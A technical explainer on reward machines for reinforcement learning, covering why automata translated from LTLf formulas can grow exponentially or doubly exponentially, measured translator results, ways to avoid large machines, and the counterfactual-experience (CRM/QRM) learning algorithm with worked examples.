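One exponential comes from translating the formula into an NFA. An NFA can branch for "or" but not for "and", because a single run has to satisfy both parts of an "and". So an NFA state is generally a set of subformulas that the rest of the sequence must satisfy together. A formula with m subformulas has 2ᵐ such sets. In the coffee task, each state needed only one formula, φ or ψ, because the agent never had two things left to achieve.

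The other exponential comes from the subset construction, which can turn 2ᵐ NFA states into as many as 2^(2ᵐ) DFA states.

Formula progression skips the NFA but has the same worst case. Its states are Boolean combinations of temporal subformulas. With m subformulas, a truth table for the combination has 2ᵐ rows, and each row can be true or false, which gives 2^(2ᵐ) possible tables. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives this bound as O(2^(2^|cl(φ)|)) for a construction of this kind, where cl(φ) is essentially the set of subformulas of φ. In the coffee task, progression combines only the two "until" formulas φ and ψ, so the bound is 2^(2²) = 16 states. The automaton uses four.

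### Counting what the states must record

These are upper bounds, and a better translator might avoid them. To show that no translator can, it is enough to count the histories that need different states. If two histories lead to the same DFA state, then after any given continuation the DFA accepts both or rejects both. So two histories need different states if some continuation satisfies the formula after one but not after the other. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest DFA has exactly one state for each group of histories that no continuation can separate in this way.

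The formula F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F aₙ requires n events, in any order. Its machine needs a separate state for each of the 2ⁿ sets of events that may have occurred so far, which gives 1,024 states for n = 10. Two histories with different sets cannot share a state. Suppose a₃ has occurred in the first history but not the second. If every event except a₃ then occurs in a single step, the task is complete after the first history but not after the second.

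An NFA also needs 2ⁿ states here. For each set S of events, it must accept the two-label sequence of S followed by all the events missing from S. If accepting runs for two different sets S and T were in the same state after the first label, the NFA would also accept S followed by the events missing from T, and T followed by the events missing from S. At least one of these sequences lacks an event and should be rejected. Each of the 2ⁿ sets therefore requires its own state, so all of the growth comes from translating the formula into an NFA.

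The formula F(a ∧ Xⁿ b), where Xⁿ stands for n copies of X, requires b to hold exactly n steps after some occurrence of a. An NFA can check this with n + 2 states. One state waits, n states count the steps after a chosen occurrence of a, and the last one accepts.

A DFA cannot choose an a in advance, so it has to record which of the last n steps contained a. If two histories differ at one of those steps, we can separate them by appending empty labels and then a single b exactly n steps after the differing step. The DFA therefore needs 2ⁿ states for the possible records and one for success. With n = 10, the NFA has 12 states and the DFA has 1,025, and all of this growth comes from making the automaton deterministic.

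**Both at once.** Imagine a panel with n lamps, where pᵢ means that lamp i is on, and a signal q that announces a check. The task is complete when the panel shows a pattern at a check that it has already shown at some step since the previous check. As a formula, this is

F(¬q ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ), where Mᵢ = (pᵢ ∧ (¬q U (q ∧ pᵢ))) ∨ (¬pᵢ ∧ (¬q U (q ∧ ¬pᵢ)))

Mᵢ means that lamp i is in the same position now as at the next check. Each lamp adds one such part, so the formula's length grows in proportion to n. The formula is co-safe because a successful check satisfies it regardless of what happens afterwards.

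An NFA can pick one step and store its pattern until the next check. It needs a waiting state, 2ⁿ states for the patterns and an accepting state. A DFA has to record every pattern shown since the last check, because any of them might match. There are 2ⁿ patterns and so 2^(2ⁿ) sets of patterns. If two histories have different sets, some pattern w belongs to only one of them, and a check that shows w leads to acceptance after that history but not the other. Each set therefore needs its own state, and the smallest DFA has exactly 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 states, including the accepting state.

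| Lamps | NFA states | DFA states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 10 | 257 |
| 4 | 18 | 65,537 |
| 5 | 34 | 4,294,967,297 |

A reward machine for this task is just as large, apart from the terminal state, because the set of recorded patterns determines whether the next check earns the reward. The blow-up can occur with only three propositions if the panel shows its pattern one lamp at a time, although the formula then grows with n² when written in the obvious way.

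The bound depends on the source language, though. Camacho and colleagues also list past-time LTL as doubly exponential, but a direct count gives a smaller bound. Whether "o at some point so far" is true after a step depends only on the new label and on whether it was true one step earlier. The same holds for "since", and "yesterday" needs only the previous value of its argument. The machine therefore needs to store only one bit per temporal operator, plus one for whether the whole formula holds now, so a past-time formula with m temporal operators needs at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ states. This means a past-time formula for the lamp task would need at least 2ⁿ temporal operators. Regular expressions also avoid one of the exponentials, because the standard construction turns them into NFAs of about the same size.

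### Published tasks

The usual reinforcement-learning tasks do not resemble the lamp panel, but many combine several ordered sequences of events that the agent can interleave freely. With n sequences of k steps each, the machine has to record how many steps of each sequence are complete, which takes (k + 1)ⁿ states if all the events are different. No two of these states can be merged. If one state is further along than another in some sequence, consider a continuation that contains only the steps of that sequence the first state still needs, plus every step of the other sequences. It completes the task from the first state but not from the second.

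For the same set of events, a reward machine needs more states when the agent has more freedom over their order. Water World, one of the test environments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, is a box of moving coloured balls that the agent has to touch. In Task 7, the agent must touch red then green, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow. These three sequences of two steps need 3³ = 27 states. Task 8 has the same six colours in two sequences of three, red then green then blue and cyan then magenta then yellow, and needs 4² = 16 states. A single sequence of all six colours would need 7 states, and six colours in any order would need 64.

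These counts include the state in which the task is complete, so the two machines have 26 and 15 ordinary states. The two strictest tasks, in which touching a ball of the wrong colour means failure, need only three ordinary states, plus the success and failure states.

The machines for tasks from the Minecraft-like gridworld are smaller still, because many of the tasks' sequences end at the same place. Building a bridge, for example, requires wood and iron in any order and then a visit to the factory. This takes five states: nothing, wood, iron, both and finished. Tracking the sequences wood–factory and iron–factory separately would take 3² = 9 states, but some of these are equivalent. If the agent has fetched only wood, it makes no difference whether it has already taken the wood to the factory, since it has to go there again with the iron. By the same kind of count, the largest of the ten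 Minecraft tasks needs eight states. In that task, the agent must get wood, use the workbench, get iron, use the toolshed and use the axe, in that order except that it can get the iron at any time before using the toolshed.

In a building of 100 cells with four actions, a tabular agent using a machine with 1,024 states may have to store up to 409,600 values, compared with 400 for the building alone. Some pairs of cell and machine state may never occur, for instance if the agent can reach the mail cell only by passing the coffee. An LTLf translator cannot remove the corresponding machine states, because its only input is the formula, not the map.

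### Labels and multiple rewards

A full transition table grows with the number of labels as well as the number of states, and a set P of propositions gives 2^|P| labels. The office gridworld has eight propositions (coffee, mail, office, decoration and the four marked cells), so it has 256 labels. A full table for the coffee machine's two ordinary states would have 512 entries, although the earlier description needed only six rows.

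Six rows suffice because Toro Icarte and colleagues label edges with propositional formulas, such as "o and not d", instead of listing labels one by one. A proposition that the task doesn't mention doubles the full table but adds no states or edges. Each cell in the office has at most one mark, so the agent can encounter only nine of the 256 labels, the empty one and the eight with a single proposition.

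The alphabet can still cause problems for programs that go through every label. The method Toro Icarte and colleagues use to compute shaping rewards is written as a maximum over all labels in each machine state. This takes 256 evaluations per state in the office, but would take more than a billion with 30 propositions. A specification that combines many formulas can easily have that many, since the joint machine reads the propositions of all of them. A program can avoid this problem by going through the outgoing edges instead.

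Rewarding several formulas can also multiply the number of states. By the theorem of Camacho and colleagues in the previous section, the product of ten four-state DFAs, one for each formula, has at most 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 states. Minimisation may shrink this product, but fewer states can be merged when each formula has its own reward.

The coffee and mail deliveries in the office are an example. If each delivery earns its own reward, the machine needs 12 states, as shown in the previous section. If the agent gets a single reward once it has delivered both, six are enough: nothing fetched, only coffee fetched, only mail fetched, both fetched, finished and failed. As with the bridge, an agent that has fetched coffee but no mail must visit the office later anyway, so whether it has already delivered the coffee doesn't matter. With separate rewards, the machine has to keep track of that delivery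 so that the agent can't earn the coffee reward twice.

### Sizes measured in practice

Most measurements come from research on LTLf synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from formulas. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that the smallest DFAs for many real-life specifications are rarely more than exponential in the length of the formula. It cites a 2012 study by Tabakov, Rozier and Vardi for this, which also found that minimal DFAs tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than the NFAs that existing programs produce. The DFAs are smaller because programs can minimise them efficiently, while the NFAs in this comparison came straight from the general construction. In principle, an NFA can always be at least as small as a DFA.

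Bansal and colleagues also ran their own tests on 454 formulas. Of these, 400 were random conjunctions of 3 to 10 smaller formulas from an existing collection, and the rest described binary counters and the game of Nim. Each translation had a limit of one hour and 8 GB of memory. The table compares a MONA-based method with two versions of Lisa. One version always lists states individually, while the full version switches to a compressed encoding when automata become large.

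| Smallest possible DFA | MONA-based | Lisa, states listed | Lisa, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 states | 111 | 123 | 137 |
| At least 10,000 | 48 | 60 | 74 |
| At least 100,000 | 8 | 16 | 26 |
| At least 500,000 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Size unknown | – | – | 21 |
| All formulas translated | 307 | 338 | 372 |

Of the 351 formulas that the full version translated and whose minimal size is known, about 60% need fewer than 1,000 states. The share is probably lower across the whole collection, because the 82 formulas that Lisa failed to translate are likely to include many large ones, and Bansal and colleagues could not minimise the automata of unknown size even with 24 hours and 190 GB. Random conjunctions are a harsh test for a reward specification, though, since someone normally writes one for a single task. Even among the random formulas, combining more parts did not always give a larger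 automaton.

Adding one bit to a counter can be enough to make translation fail. In longer runs, limited to 8 hours and 32 GB of memory, MONA translated a formula about a 14-bit counter in 11 seconds but could not finish the 15-bit version. With two counters, it took 14 seconds for 7 bits each and failed at 8. A 15-bit counter has 32,768 values and a pair of 8-bit counters has 65,536 combinations, so the two failures occur at a similar scale. Lisa translated the formula for a single 20-bit counter, but took almost five hours.

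De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu ran into the same obstacle with a different counter game, in which the agent decides whether to grant requests to increase the counter. They tested three programs on up to 10 bits, using a laptop and a limit of 1,000 seconds, and none got beyond 8 bits. In the fastest program, translation took most of the running time. The formulas and computers differ, so the 8 bits here and the 14 bits above cannot be used to rank the translators. In both cases the smallest DFA grows exponentially with the number of bits, regardless of the software used.

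Translation can also fail when the final automaton is small. For example, F(a ∧ X²⁰ b) ∧ G ¬a is impossible to satisfy, so its smallest DFA has a single state. But a program that translates the two parts separately must build a 1,048,577-state automaton for the left part before combining them. Progression on the whole formula would avoid this, because any label with a makes the formula false immediately.

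Li and colleagues note that large specifications are usually conjunctions, so the order of these steps matters. The order also helps explain why so few translations failed in the test from *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* described earlier, which did not first have to combine the separate automata into one explicit DFA.

### Patterns that stay small

The same counting argument can be used before running any software. The machine stays small if it only has to record a position in one sequence, the time since the latest event, or whether anything has gone wrong. It grows quickly if it has to record several independent facts. A small change in wording often determines which case applies.

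| Smaller version | States for n = 10 | Larger version | States for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n events in a fixed order | n + 1 = 11 | The same events in any order | 2ⁿ = 1,024 |
| b at most n steps after some a | n + 2 = 12 | b exactly n steps after some a | 2ⁿ + 1 = 1,025 |
| One penalty for the first breakage of any of n objects | 2 | A separate penalty for the first breakage of each object | 2ⁿ = 1,024 |
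| n kinds of item to the office, one reward at the end | 2ⁿ + 1 = 1,025 | A separate reward for each kind | 3ⁿ = 59,049 |

The deadline in the second row (b one to n steps after a) needs relatively few states because the machine only has to track the latest a. Any b that comes soon enough after an earlier a also comes soon enough after the latest one. With an exact delay, b may come at the right time after an earlier a but not after the latest, so the machine has to track them all.

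A smaller machine can be a worse specification. Fixing the order of ten errands reduces the machine from 1,024 states to 11, but it may force the agent to cross the building several times when one round would have been enough. The original Minecraft tasks prescribed a complete order, and Toro Icarte and colleagues removed every ordering that the task did not need. Their machines were still small, with at most eight states per task. For ten errands that can be done in any order, whoever writes the specification has to weigh shorter routes against a machine about a hundred times larger.

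## How can a very large machine be avoided?

A large machine takes time to build and memory to store, and the agent needs experience in each of its states. Most remedies reduce only one or two of these requirements. The ten errands in any order are a good test case because any DFA for that task needs at least 1,024 states.

### Combining small automata and compressing the states

The formula F a₁ ∧ … ∧ F a₁₀ is a conjunction of ten parts, and each part has a DFA with two states. A program can run the ten DFAs side by side without listing the 1,024 combinations of their states. It stores ten bits, sets bit i to 1 when aᵢ occurs, and gives the reward when all ten bits are 1.

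A symbolic representation encodes the state in a few propositions and uses Boolean formulas to describe the initial state, the transitions and the accepting states. N states need only about log₂ N bits. Bansal and colleagues store these formulas as decision diagrams, which compress the set of states as well as the labels on each state's transitions. Spot uses such diagrams only for the labels.

Combining automata symbolically has a drawback, because minimising a symbolic automaton is expensive and programs usually skip it. Bansal and colleagues found that minimisation typically makes a DFA two to three times smaller. In symbolic form that saves only one or two bits, but the waste accumulates if a program combines dozens of automata and never minimises. Their tool Lisa therefore starts with explicit lists of states and changes over later:

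1. It translates each conjunct into its own minimal DFA.
2. It combines the two smallest DFAs, minimises the result and puts it back with the others.
3. It converts everything to symbolic form once the two smallest DFAs both have more than 800 states, or once their product could have more than 2,500. (For the Nim formulas, where minimisation helps more, the second limit was 300,000.)
4. It combines the remaining automata without minimising.

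The formulas in the 2019 tests had between 3 and 200 parts, but Lisa needed only one to three symbolic combinations for each. Its results usually used one or two more bits than the minimal DFA. A version that was symbolic from the start could not translate the formulas for two counters of more than seven bits each. The older MONA-based method was still the fastest for DFAs with fewer than 50,000 states, so Lisa would offer little benefit for an ordinary reward machine.

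Li and colleagues went further in 2025 by combining the parts during the search for a controller. In this setting, the environment controls some propositions, the agent controls the others, and the agent has to satisfy the formula whatever the environment does. Their tool, Cosy, checks each conjunct separately and stops if the agent cannot guarantee one of them. Otherwise, it merges all the states from which the agent cannot guarantee success into one losing state, then combines the results. With 30 minutes per problem, Cosy solved 3,149 of 3,380 problems, compared with 3,000 for the next best tool and 2,169 for Lisa. About half of the problems were conjunctions, and Cosy solved 1,590 of those. In 1,031 of these, one conjunct was impossible to guarantee on its own, so Cosy stopped without combining anything.

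These results are weak evidence about reward machines, because Cosy produces a strategy rather than a complete DFA and discards every state from which a hostile environment could prevent success. A learning agent needs many of those states. In Water World, for example, the agent could in principle never touch the balls if they always moved away, but in practice they don't, and the agent should learn to touch them.

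Symbolic storage also has limits of its own. In the worst case a doubly exponential DFA still needs exponentially many bits, as De Giacomo and colleagues point out in their work on restraining bolts. A panel of ten lamps from the previous section would need more than 1,024 bits. And compression does not reduce what the agent has to learn. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) derives an upper bound on the number of samples that one algorithm needs. With N for the number of DFA states, and leaving out minor factors, it is

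( |S| N |A| H³ / ε² + |S|² N² |A| H⁴ / ε ) · log(1/δ)

H is the length of an episode, ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger shortfall. For the ten errands, N is 1,024, even if the program stores the state in ten bits. The bound applies to an algorithm that learns about each state separately, so an agent that shares knowledge between states may need fewer samples.

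### Writing the formula about the past

A past-time formula describes the history up to now, and two rules are enough to keep its truth value up to date:

- Y α ("yesterday α") is true now if α was true one step ago.
- α S β ("α since β") is true now if β is true now, or if α is true now and α S β was true one step ago.

The rule for "since" resembles the progression rule for "until", but it leaves nothing open. After each label, "until" may still depend on what happens later, which is why progression has to keep a disjunction of possible futures. "Since" is simply true or false, which is why the count in the previous section needed only one bit per temporal operator. (With rewards on the transitions, the machine does not need the extra bit for the whole formula.)

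With O α ("once α") for "α now or at some earlier step", the past-time version of the coffee task described earlier is

o ∧ O c ∧ ¬O d ∧ ¬Y O(o ∧ O c)

The last part rules out an earlier delivery and so prevents repeated payments.

| Label | O c | O d | O(o ∧ O c) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {c} | true | false | false | 0 |
| ∅ | true | false | false | 0 |
| {o} | true | false | true | 1 |
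| {o} | true | false | true | 0 |

The operator Y needs no extra bit here, because it refers to the old value of the third bit. Three bits allow eight combinations, but only six can occur, since a delivery requires coffee. Minimisation merges the four from which the agent can earn nothing more into one state. The resulting three states are the two ordinary states of the office machine and its terminal state.

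A published proof confirms that the doubly exponential bound of Camacho and colleagues is too high for past-time LTL. In *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2020), De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues prove that a past-time formula φ has a DFA of size at most 2^O(|φ|), even if it contains regular expressions. They replace each past operator with its future counterpart, which gives a formula about the reversed sequence. They then turn this formula into an alternating automaton, whose transitions can combine next states with "and" as well as "or", and whose size grows only linearly with the formula. By a result from 1981, this automaton can be converted into a DFA that reads the sequence in its original order and whose states are sets of the alternating automaton's states. Each set amounts to a list of yes-or-no values, much like the bits above.

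This idea is older than reward machines. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) describes PLTLSIM, an algorithm that labels each state with all the subformulas that are true of the history and generates states forward from the initial one. *The Transformation Logics* (2023) shows that the compact version is at most a constant factor larger than the formula. "Yesterday" becomes a one-step delay, and α S β becomes a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that turns on when β is true and turns off when α is false.

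However, past-time logic does not make the task itself simpler. The errand formula O a₁ ∧ … ∧ O a₁₀ still needs 1,024 states, because the smallest DFA depends only on which sequences the formula accepts. The logic guarantees only that the machine is never doubly exponential in the length of the formula. And some tasks with a short future formula, such as the lamp panel, have no short past formula.

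Automatically translating an LTLf formula into past form does not avoid the large machine, because the best general method known to De Giacomo and colleagues builds that machine along the way. The method first turns the formula into a DFA, which may be doubly exponential in the formula's size, and then turns the DFA into a past formula, which may be exponentially larger again. Whether this triple exponential can be improved is an open question. Whoever specifies the task therefore has to write it in past form from the start, which is often easy. For example, "The agent is at p₂₃ and has passed through p₁₂" is p₂₃ ∧ O p₁₂ in past form and F(p₁₂ ∧ F(p₂₃ ∧ final)) in LTLf.

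### Creating states only when the agent reaches them

Formula progression can also run during learning. The agent starts with the original formula, rewrites it after every real step, and looks up the result in a table. If the new formula is not there yet, the agent adds it with a new set of q-values.

Building states only as the agent reaches them leaves out those that the environment makes impossible, which a translator cannot identify from the formula alone. Suppose the ten errands lie along a single corridor and the agent starts at one end. It can only complete them in order, so it reaches only 11 of the full DFA's 1,024 states. In an open building, the agent can reach more states, but each episode adds at most ten new ones.

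LPOPL, an earlier algorithm by Toro Icarte and colleagues, also uses formulas as states. It keeps a separate q-function for each formula that progression can produce and updates all of them after each step in the environment. According to Camacho and colleagues, it handles a subset of LTL and learned much faster than standard q-learning methods while keeping their convergence guarantees. But these updates can undo the saving described here, because the agent needs a list of the formulas to update, and listing them all before training means building the whole machine. A compromise is to update only the formulas the agent has met so far.

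An agent that builds states on demand also cannot minimise the machine, because minimisation requires the complete automaton. Any duplicate states that the test for equivalent formulas misses will therefore remain. It is also impossible to inspect the whole machine before training or compute shaping rewards from it.

*New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA* (Lidell and Piterman, 2026) shows that, for infinite sequences, progression can also handle formulas that mix past and future operators. This is difficult because a past operator that is evaluated only later may depend on the current label. For example, X(p S q) means that "p since q" holds at the next step. The next label must contain p or q if the current label contains q, and must contain q otherwise. The method records this by switching each past operator between a weaker and a stronger version after each label. Past operators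 are useful because LTL with them can be exponentially more concise than LTL without them, according to a proof the paper cites.

### One policy that reads the remaining task

In all the methods so far, the agent learns separate values for each machine state. It therefore learns the same route to the office twice, once with coffee and once with mail. A neural network can share this knowledge between states if its input includes a description of the remaining task.

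LTL2Action, published by Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues in 2021, progresses the formula after each step and encodes the result with a graph neural network. The network passes information along the branches of the formula's syntax tree. The policy network receives this encoding and the environment observation. Each training episode uses a new random formula, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the formula becomes true and −1 if it becomes false.

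The description of the remaining task can be short even if the machine has many states. For F(a ∧ X¹⁰ b), the remaining task is the original formula plus at most ten alternatives of the form "b in k steps". The network takes this short list as input, whereas a table would need entries for 1,025 states.

Vaezipoor and colleagues drew their formulas from sets of up to about 10³⁹ tasks, and the trained agent could follow formulas it had never seen. The agent could not have memorised so many tasks one by one, but the number is less impressive than it looks, because a few templates with many possible propositions are enough to produce it.

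Other methods let the policy read an automaton instead. In 2024, Beyazit Yalcinkaya and colleagues proposed an encoding for conjunctions of DFAs that processes each DFA separately. For ten four-state DFAs, the network's input covers 40 states rather than the roughly one million in their product. DeepLTL, published by Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate in 2025, translates a new formula into an automaton on infinite sequences and looks for paths through it that satisfy the formula. Its policy reads such a path as a sequence of labels to reach and labels to avoid. Jackermeier and Abate report that DeepLTL satisfied unseen formulas more often and more quickly than earlier methods, including formulas about endless behaviour such as G F A. But DeepLTL still has to build an automaton for each new formula, so it reduces the computation needed for learning but not for translation.

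Unlike tabular Q-learning on the product, a shared policy is not guaranteed to converge to the optimum. It may also fail on formulas that differ in length or structure from those it was trained on, and these failures can't be predicted from the formula alone. For a single task with a small machine, training a shared policy on thousands of random formulas takes more work than it saves.

### Machines that call other machines

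Some machines are large only because they contain the same part many times. In 2023 Daniel Furelos-Blanco and colleagues proposed hierarchies of reward machines, in which an edge can call another machine. The called machine runs until it accepts, and then the calling machine resumes, like a program after a subroutine call. A machine may not call itself, directly or indirectly, so every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine.

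Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that the size of the flat machine can grow exponentially with the number of levels in the hierarchy. For example, suppose the lowest machine describes one coffee delivery with three states: no coffee, coffee and delivered. Each machine above it calls the one below twice, which also takes three states. With ten levels above the lowest machine, the top machine describes 1,024 deliveries. The hierarchy's 11 machines have 33 states, whereas the flat machine has 2,049.

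The agent still passes through over 2,000 positions, since a position includes the stage reached in every machine waiting for a call to finish. The agent has less to learn because it uses one sub-policy for all 1,024 deliveries. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report that agents learned faster with a hand-written hierarchy than with the equivalent flat machine. They also had agents infer the hierarchy's machines from experience, which worked for some tasks whose flat machines were too large to infer.

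A shared sub-policy can be suboptimal when the best way to carry out a subtask depends on what comes next. For example, if there are two offices, the agent should sometimes deliver coffee to the more distant one because it is closer to the next errand, but a sub-policy trained only to deliver coffee will choose the nearer one.

Hierarchies also do not help when the agent can interleave its subtasks, because they describe a more restrictive task. Task 7 in Water World consists of three pairs of colours and needs 27 states. A hierarchy needs 17, with 8 in a top machine that only records which pairs are complete and 9 in three small machines for the pairs. But while the machine for red and green is running, touching blue doesn't count, so an agent that touches blue on its way to green has to touch it again later.

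### Why an NFA cannot simply replace the DFA

For F(a ∧ X¹⁰ b), the NFA has 12 states and the DFA has 1,025. An NFA accepts a sequence if any run accepts it. If we put the NFA into the product and let the agent choose among its transitions as if they were extra actions, the agent has to commit to a run as it goes, though it may not be clear until the end which run accepts.

A shorter version of the formula, F(a ∧ X b), shows how an NFA can change the optimal policy. Suppose an episode has three steps, a holds at every step, and b holds at step 2 and at step 3 with probability ½ each, independently. The formula is satisfied if b holds at either step, which has probability ¾. In the NFA, the agent has to pick one occurrence of a and wait for b one step later, so it succeeds with probability ½ whichever it picks. If the agent could instead take an action that completes the task with probability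 0.6, it would choose that action, even though waiting for b satisfies the formula with probability ¾.

The program could keep track of every possible run at once, but that is the subset construction and leads straight back to the DFA.

De Giacomo and colleagues note in their pure-past paper that an NFA is sufficient for planning when each action has only one possible outcome, because the planner can choose the actions and the matching run together. A learning agent could also use the NFA, but it would have to learn by trial and error which NFA transitions to choose as well as which actions to take.

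In random environments, only restricted forms of nondeterminism are safe. Lidell and Piterman explain that limit-deterministic automata are useful there. These automata read infinite sequences, and their accepting states all lie in a deterministic part, so an accepting run makes only finitely many guesses. For example, the formula F G a requires a to hold forever from some step on. The automaton waits in one state and at some point jumps to another, where it fails if a is ever false. The agent can delay the jump until it reaches a part of the environment where it can keep a true forever, so having to guess doesn't reduce its chance of satisfying the formula.

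In 2020 Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues named the general condition, calling an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance in the product equals the best probability of satisfying the formula. The usual constructions from LTL produce limit-deterministic automata that meet this condition, but not every limit-deterministic automaton does.

For finite tasks, the same condition rules out any saving in states. In an environment that produces random labels and may stop at any step, the agent loses nothing only if it is always in an NFA state that accepts every continuation the formula still allows. If a continuation satisfies the formula after one history but not after another, the agent must therefore be in different states after the two histories. The smallest DFA has different states only for such histories, so an NFA that is safe in every environment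 has at least as many states. A smaller NFA can be safe only in particular environments, such as a gridworld where every move succeeds, so its user has to check that the environment is one of them.

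## How does an agent learn from steps it did not take in that task stage?

After each step, an agent that runs ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP updates a value only for the current machine state. If it has learned the way to the office without coffee, it still has to learn the same way again with coffee. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), a method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, avoids this repetition. After every step, the agent also works out what would have happened if the machine had been in each of its other states, and it learns from all the results. This takes no extra trials, because the agent can evaluate the machine's transition and reward functions for any machine state.

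### The algorithm

In its tabular form, CRM repeats five steps:

1. In environment state s and machine state u, the agent chooses an action a. Usually this is the action with the highest q(s, u, a), and occasionally a random one.
2. It takes the action, observes s′ and computes the label σ = L(s, a, s′).
3. For every ordinary machine state ū, it computes the next machine state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, σ) and the reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū, σ). In a general reward machine, r̄ is the result of applying the function δᵣ(ū) to (s, a, s′).
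4. For every ū, it moves q(s, ū, a) part of the way towards r̄ + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, ū′, a′), or towards r̄ alone if s′ or ū′ is terminal.
5. It continues from s′ and the real next machine state, δᵤ(u, σ).

Ordinary Q-learning on the product performs steps 3 and 4 only for u. The extra updates change the agent's q-values, but not where it is, what stage the task has reached or what reward it actually receives.

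Suppose the agent has no coffee yet and moves from a corridor cell s into the office next to it. The label is {o}. All values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target | New q(s, ū, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (real) | u₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| u₁ (counterfactual) | terminal | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 |

The agent's real experience shows only that entering the office without coffee earns no reward, but the counterfactual experience shows that the same move would complete the task if the agent had coffee. A second visit would raise the value of making that move with coffee to 0.75.

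If the agent later walks from a neighbouring cell x to s, again without coffee, the target for that move in u₁ is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its value rises to 0.225. Value therefore spreads backwards from the office through the u₁ part of the table before the agent has ever held coffee. Once it reaches a coffee cell, the agent's first step onto that cell also raises a value in u₀, because coffee takes the machine from u₀ to u₁. With ordinary Q-learning, no value would rise above 0 until the agent had fetched coffee and then happened to carry it to the office. Sharing also works in the other direction, since an agent that crosses a second coffee cell while carrying coffee learns where to find coffee in u₀.

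Toro Icarte and colleagues started their gridworld experiments with all values at 2 instead of 0. No return in the coffee task can exceed 1, so updates at first lower the values, and the agent prefers actions it has tried less often. The step into the office would lower the value in u₀ from 2 to 1.9 and the value in u₁ from 2 to 1.5. CRM then shares exploration as well, because a useless move in u₀ also lowers that move's value in u₁, which gives the agent less reason to try it again there.

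An implementation has to compute the reward and check whether the task has ended separately for each machine state. The pseudocode on Alechina and Logan's slides instead uses the real machine state's reward and end test for every counterfactual experience. Code that followed it literally would leave q(s, u₁, a) at 0 in the example. After a real delivery, it would also give u₀ a reward of 1, which would teach the agent to enter the office without coffee.

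### Why the extra updates are valid

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps visiting every state–action pair. Their proof is short because the standard convergence proof for Q-learning (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) still applies. That proof requires each update of q(s, u, a) to use a next state drawn with the correct probability. In the product MDP, this probability is p(s′ | s, a), which does not depend on u. A next cell s′ that the agent reached in u₀ is therefore an equally valid sample for u₁, and the machine determines the corresponding next machine state and reward.

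The condition on visits is also easier to meet, because trying action a once in cell s updates q(s, ū, a) for every machine state ū. It is therefore enough for the agent to keep trying every action in every cell, whatever the machine state. In a building of 100 cells with four actions, that is 400 combinations, however many states the machine has. The theorem gives no bound on the speed of learning, however, and it does not cover neural networks.

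**Machine states that change the environment.** The argument fails if the probability of reaching s′ depends on the machine state. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi et al., 2026) studies such environments. In one, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid and treats a patient. At first, the patient's symptom level rises by 1 with probability 0.75 at each step, unless the agent gives medicine. Once the agent has visited one gene site, then a second, then the first again and finally a third, the level instead falls by 1 with probability 0.75. A five-state DFA tracks the visits. Its state affects how the symptoms change, but the reward depends only on the symptoms.

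Full sharing would make the automaton useless in this environment. Every DFA state would receive the same samples and rewards, so values that started equal across the five DFA states would stay equal. The agent would then not learn that completing the sequence is beneficial. Corazza and colleagues therefore share a step only among DFA states with the same dynamics. A step before the change updates the four earlier states, and a step after it updates only the last. With this restriction, the convergence guarantee holds again. In their setting, the agent must also infer the DFA from experience, and while its current guess is wrong, it may still update values with samples from the wrong dynamics.

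A designer can also add whatever changes the dynamics to the environment state. For example, if a robot moves more slowly with a full cup, s can record whether it is carrying one. The theorem then holds again, but the two stages no longer share experience, because a step without a cup now updates values for "no cup, u₁", a combination that never occurs.

A similar problem arises when the agent cannot see the full environment state. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms on a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear in either the green or the blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. One of the paper's reward machines has separate states for "no cookie", "a cookie in one of the two rooms", "cookie in the green room" and "cookie in the blue room". Suppose the agent enters the green room and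 finds a cookie. That cannot happen in the state "cookie in the blue room", so using this experience to update that state would teach the agent to look in the wrong place.

Their remedy is to share an experience only with machine states in which it seems possible. This solves only part of the problem, because an experience can be possible in two states but more likely in one of them. For example, an agent that has just found the blue room empty is certain to find the cookie in the green room. If it shares that success with the state "a cookie in one of the two rooms", where the chance of finding the cookie in the green room may be only one half, it will overestimate the value of going to the green room in that state.

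### One Q-function or many

CRM is a reformulation of an earlier algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues published in 2018. QRM keeps a separate function q_u(s, a) for every machine state u and updates all of them after each step:

q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α [ δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a) ], where u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))

Although the functions are separate, the target for q_u₀ uses q_u₁ when a step takes the machine from u₀ to u₁. This passes the value of delivering coffee back to the stage of fetching it.

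In the tabular case, QRM and CRM are the same algorithm. Splitting CRM's table q(s, u, a) by machine state u gives QRM's tables, and both algorithms make the same updates, so the convergence theorem applies to both.

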